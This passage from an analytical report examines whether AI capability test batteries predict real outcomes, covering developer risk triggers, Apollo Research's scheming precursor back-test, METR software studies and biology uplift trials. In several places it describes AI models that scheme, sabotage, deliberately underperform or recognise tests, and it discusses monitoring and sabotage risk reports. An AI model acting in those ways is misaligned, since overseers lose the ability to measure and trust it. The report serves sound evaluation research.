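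The trigger for deep dives has a similar weakness. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but a score above a threshold doesn't require a deep dive. The Safety Advisory Group makes a holistic judgement from all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't work out the pipeline's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, even if they know how good the automated tests are. The people making the judgement may also be under pressure to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who run the assessments from those who build the models, and notes that some developers also separate them from the final decision-makers.

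Fixed rules also have problems. Anthropic's fourfold trigger relied on effective compute, which the company described as a fairly new concept and an open research question. In 2024, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because predefined tests might miss new risks or give a warning too early. A precise rule can also be based on the wrong quantity. For example, a model might become far better at using tools while its scores on the benchmarks behind the trigger change little.

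One sensible compromise is a fixed minimum that managers can exceed but not waive. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way, because the official in charge could order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither trigger. Fixed rules also make lapses easier to see. Anthropic could report that its evaluations were three days late only because the policy set a deadline.

### When a cheap test can no longer rule out danger

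A screen often clears a model by showing that it fails at something easier than the dangerous task. The AI R&D-4 threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, the test can't show whether it is also good enough to replace the researcher.

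OpenAI also acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it.

METR estimated time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates were imprecise, but they suggest that by early 2026, a test with tasks of two to eight hours could no longer rule out much about what leading models could do.

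In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it repeated a warning from both models' system cards that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic therefore added a different kind of evidence, the sabotage risk report. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The 2025 policy required a written argument about the risks of misaligned goals only after a model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic produced the Opus 4.6 report without waiting for a test to show that the model had crossed it.

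The regular Risk Reports extend this approach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. Anthropic says the case could fail if, among other possibilities, models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, change suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than it expects.

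An argument like this still works after models pass a particular benchmark, but it is much harder to check than a score, and nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate. It also leaves open how large an improvement must be to require a new analysis. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that Anthropic's report describes two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the stronger one a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview had been. The policy lets Anthropic include models voluntarily, so the model's inclusion doesn't show whether a noticeable improvement counts as a significant one.

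In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

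OpenAI reached this conclusion from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, and acted before the testing was finished. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. Letting a short evaluation trigger safeguards before longer tests makes sense for a capability that could cause harm before release, for example if someone stole the model, because a full battery might take weeks.

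It is less clear what the trigger obliged OpenAI to do. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI noted that it had sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. With Astra, it allowed development to continue under the stricter controls. OpenAI may have considered those controls sufficient for the Critical level, but its announcement described them only as appropriate for the model's capabilities.

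## Do battery results predict later outcomes?

A developer who acts on a test result assumes that it predicts something beyond the test. The easiest way to check a short battery is to compare its results with those of the full one. A more demanding check is whether an earlier battery predicts the results of a later one, for instance whether a test of component skills gives warning before models can do the whole dangerous task. The most demanding check is whether a battery predicts something outside testing, such as whether programmers finish their work sooner.

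Most studies of shortened benchmarks test only whether the short version's results agree with the full version's. A short battery can agree closely with a full one and still fail to predict later outcomes, because it has the same faults. For example, a ten-question quiz on the rules of the road might rank people almost exactly as a hundred-question quiz does, but neither quiz measures how well they can park.

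Even if the full battery does predict an outcome, the short one may not. Suppose the short and full batteries correlate at r₁ and the full battery correlates with the outcome at r₂. The correlation between the short battery and the outcome can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ is 0.95 and r₂ is 0.5, the range is 0.20 to 0.75. At the low end, the evaluator has cut the items that predicted the outcome.

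### Apollo Research's back-test

In May 2024, Apollo Research wrote a set of precursor evaluations for scheming, in which a model uses deception or sabotage to pursue a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. Some tasks required a model to reason about itself, and others to track what another person knew. That December, Apollo published evaluations of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) then examined whether the precursor results would have predicted the scheming results.

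Apollo ran every evaluation 100 times on each of 22 models. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. With 100 runs, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 percentage points, so luck in individual attempts can't explain much of what Apollo found.

In its main analysis, Apollo looked for a rule that could work as an alarm, such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". A model that breaks the rule is a miss, and one that passes the precursor threshold but stays below the scheming threshold is a false alarm. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level, combining ten for the precursors with ten for scheming.

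Some threshold pairs produced few misses, but often only because the rule was almost trivial, such as when it set the scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs, those with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold, had misses. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

The easy precursor tasks were somewhat useful for predicting results on the easy scheming tasks. The hard ones were neutral or misleading, mainly because of a floor effect. Many models scored zero on them, and any of these models that then did well on the scheming tasks counted as a miss, whatever threshold the evaluator chose. Apollo traced many of the zeros to tasks that depended on a single unexpected insight. Even very capable models often lacked that insight, which made the hard precursors harder than the behaviour they were meant to precede.

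Apollo described the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one small suite. The scheming evaluations also measured a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do, and a precursor test of ability can't be expected to predict a tendency. Some critics doubt that such evaluations measure scheming at all. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, argues that scheming requires intent, so the model would have to act of its own accord. If he is right, some of the poor prediction may be due to flaws in the scheming evaluations.

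However, the back-test favored the precursors in one respect, because Apollo could see both sets of results while looking for good thresholds, which a developer waiting for an alarm could not.

Apollo advises evaluators to try measuring the capability of concern directly before building a precursor test. This is good advice when models can already do some of the task. When no model can, a direct test also has a floor effect, and Apollo acknowledges that direct measurement isn't always possible. Evaluators who must rely on precursors can at least repeat Apollo's check whenever new models come out.

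### From passing tests to useful code

Software is a useful field for comparing benchmark results with outcomes, because many benchmark items come from real projects. A patch solves an item in SWE-bench Verified if it passes a set of automated tests. However, the maintainers of a real project may reject working code because it is hard to read or breaks something else.

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

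After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24.2 points below the benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 30 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on 47 patches. The true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so a raw approval rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate from about 43% to 63%.

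A constant gap between the benchmark score and approval wouldn't distort the size of a gain, but a growing gap would. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore shows clearly that the benchmark overstates usefulness, but it doesn't establish whether the benchmark also overstates gains over time.

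Two of the model upgrades in METR's sample show that gains on a benchmark can differ from the gains its users see. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers approved hardly any more patches, because many of the new passes had poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. The benchmark alone would make the first upgrade look larger. The sample had only 95 issues, so part of this pattern could be due to chance.

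The benchmark's tests also reject some working solutions. OpenAI attributes this to developers writing a project's tests to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 18%.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems.

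### Do better scores make programmers faster?

Code that a maintainer would accept can still take longer to produce with AI than without it. Becker and colleagues tested this for METR between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

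METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The table shows how AI affected the time tasks took.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

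The shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter is statistically significant at face value, even though the two intervals overlap slightly, but the trials didn't measure quite the same thing. By late 2025, many developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

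METR thinks these problems probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and calls the data very weak evidence for how much the benefit had grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports the concern about missing tasks, because those are the tasks developers had most reason to leave out.

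Asking people how much AI helps them avoids having to find volunteers to work without it, but their answers may be badly wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the first trial, which measured a slowdown. Both results could be true, because the survey asked about value rather than speed and its respondents weren't the people in the trial. METR is sceptical of the size of the estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates.

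In the latest follow-up, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

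This design is well suited to detecting gains because it measures the difference between two models directly, and participants don't have to work without AI or choose their own task. But it covers only one task, with a result that a computer can measure in seconds, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Benchmark designers also favour work of this kind because it is easy to score. METR's November 2026 capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer can't assume that gains on automatically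 scored tasks carry over to tasks that call for judgement.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result raised concern that such a model could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Two later studies tested how much models help novices, one using computer-based tasks and the other using laboratory work.

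Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices work on eight sets of biology problems with either AI models or only the internet. Ten people without a scientific or technical background alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with such a background mostly did one programming task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. But the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even in screen-based work a model's own score can overstate what a person will achieve with it.

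*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for the research organisation Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The novices worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that were a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

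The researchers registered their main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit from AI, but it couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

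So few people finished that the trial had little power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group by the formula for separate samples, four times as many as took part.

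Finer measures gave more sign that AI helped. On the simplest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest a modest benefit that the count of complete successes was too coarse to show.

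The two studies' confidence intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, since the interval for the computer-based effect starts at 2.63 and the interval for the pooled laboratory effect ends at 2.62. The comparison is rough because the studies used different participants, tasks and measures, but it suggests that a large gain on biology questions may become a much smaller one in hands-on laboratory work.

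Experts who knew how well models did on the benchmarks also expected more success than the trial found. A group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 27% prediction was clearly too high, since 4 successes among the 77 people with AI are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%. The predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates was still compatible with the trial, because it lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Some of that agreement may be premature, because the trial could rule out so little.

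### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

The trial's result had seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged part of that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task, which began with choosing materials and a method on a computer.

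In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several, and according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. Based on the original count of 56, the success rate at the bench would have been 21%.

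If the other 31 had started with a correct plan and done equally well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed the models' mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. But it means a shortage of hands-on skill can't explain all the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A test of that one planning step might therefore have predicted the result better than a broad biology benchmark did. Nobody has yet shown that the newer models' better advice leads to more success in the lab, and testing that would take another trial.

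### Why validation is difficult

Researchers have few models to test, and many are closely related. Suppose the 22 models in a back-test came in families of about four, with a correlation of 0.7 between results within a family. They would count as only about seven independent models under the design-effect formula. The correlation between battery results and later outcomes has to exceed 0.42 to be statistically significant with 22 independent models, and 0.75 with seven.

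Models also tend to improve at everything together, so two unrelated tests can appear to predict each other because newer models do better on both. Apollo's precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of model intelligence, and its scheming scores correlated at 0.41 with the same measure. If the precursors measured nothing relevant to scheming except general intelligence, the two sets of scores would still correlate at about 0.82 × 0.41, or 0.34. A precursor test is useful only if it predicts better than general ability does.

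Evaluators can check for this by comparing changes between versions instead of levels. If a battery tracks a skill, an unusually large gain on it should go with an unusually large gain in the outcome. This comparison is also closer to what a developer looking for early gains needs to know, but the changes are smaller and noisier than the scores, so the check takes more data.

The most serious outcomes are rare, so there are few cases to check a battery against. To show with 95% confidence that a battery misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models, evaluators would need to test it on 29 dangerous models without a miss. They could instead use laboratory successes or completed practice attacks, which are more common than real disasters, but they would then have to show that these substitutes predict real disasters.

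A correct warning can also look like a false alarm later if the developer responds by adding safeguards that prevent the harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the outcome in a controlled setting with the safeguards off, as the laboratory trial did by using models without their usual safety filters. This measures what the model makes possible, and the developer has to assess the safeguards separately.

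Human trials are often out of date by the time they end. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its organisers in a post published by METR (2026). Setting up the trial had taken four people more than a year. It ended in August 2025, the paper appeared the following February, and the reanalysis of the models' mistakes came nine months after that. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the post.

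A model that deliberately underperforms or recognises a test can bias short and long batteries alike.

### What a sound validation study would look like

Researchers should begin by writing down the outcome, the battery and the score that will count as a warning. Otherwise they can find a seemingly perfect predictor by chance. If two of ten earlier models crossed a danger threshold, a battery with no connection to the danger would still rank those two at the top one time in 45. Researchers who tried 20 unrelated batteries would have a 36% chance of finding at least one that seemed to predict the danger perfectly.

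They should then test the rule on models released later. As with shortened benchmarks, randomly splitting existing models wouldn't show whether the rule still works on stronger ones. It would also put models closely related to the test models in the group used to set the threshold.

Researchers should give the outcome test to every later model, or at least to all the flagged models and a random sample of the rest. If they follow up only the flagged models, they can't count the cases the battery missed. The people who measure the outcome shouldn't know the battery's results.

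Misses and false alarms need separate reporting because a single accuracy figure can hide a bad alarm. In an invented study of 30 later models, ten cross the threshold, and the battery flags eight of them along with five of the other 20:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6% to 51% |
| Safe models flagged | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11% to 47% |
| Models classified correctly | 23 of 30 (77%) | 59% to 88% |

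The overall figure of 77% is only 10 points higher than the 67% a battery would get by never flagging anything. The first row matters most for safety, and it shows that even a study with 30 models can't rule out that the battery misses half of the dangerous ones. The researchers should also report how well a simple rule would have done, such as flagging every model above a certain score for general ability.

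The METR post proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release, while independent teams run large human trials about every six months to check whether benchmark results still mean what people think they mean. The post limits this proposal to releases where the risk between trials is tolerable and the developer can reverse or restrict the release if a trial reveals a problem, so it wouldn't be enough for a model whose weights anyone can download.

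The post also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once it has participants. That is true if they can all use whichever model they like, as in the laboratory trial. But measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate group for each model, and with success rates as low as in 2025, each group would need hundreds of people. Scoring the steps of a task would reduce that number, provided that researchers also check whether people who get further are more likely to finish when they have more time.
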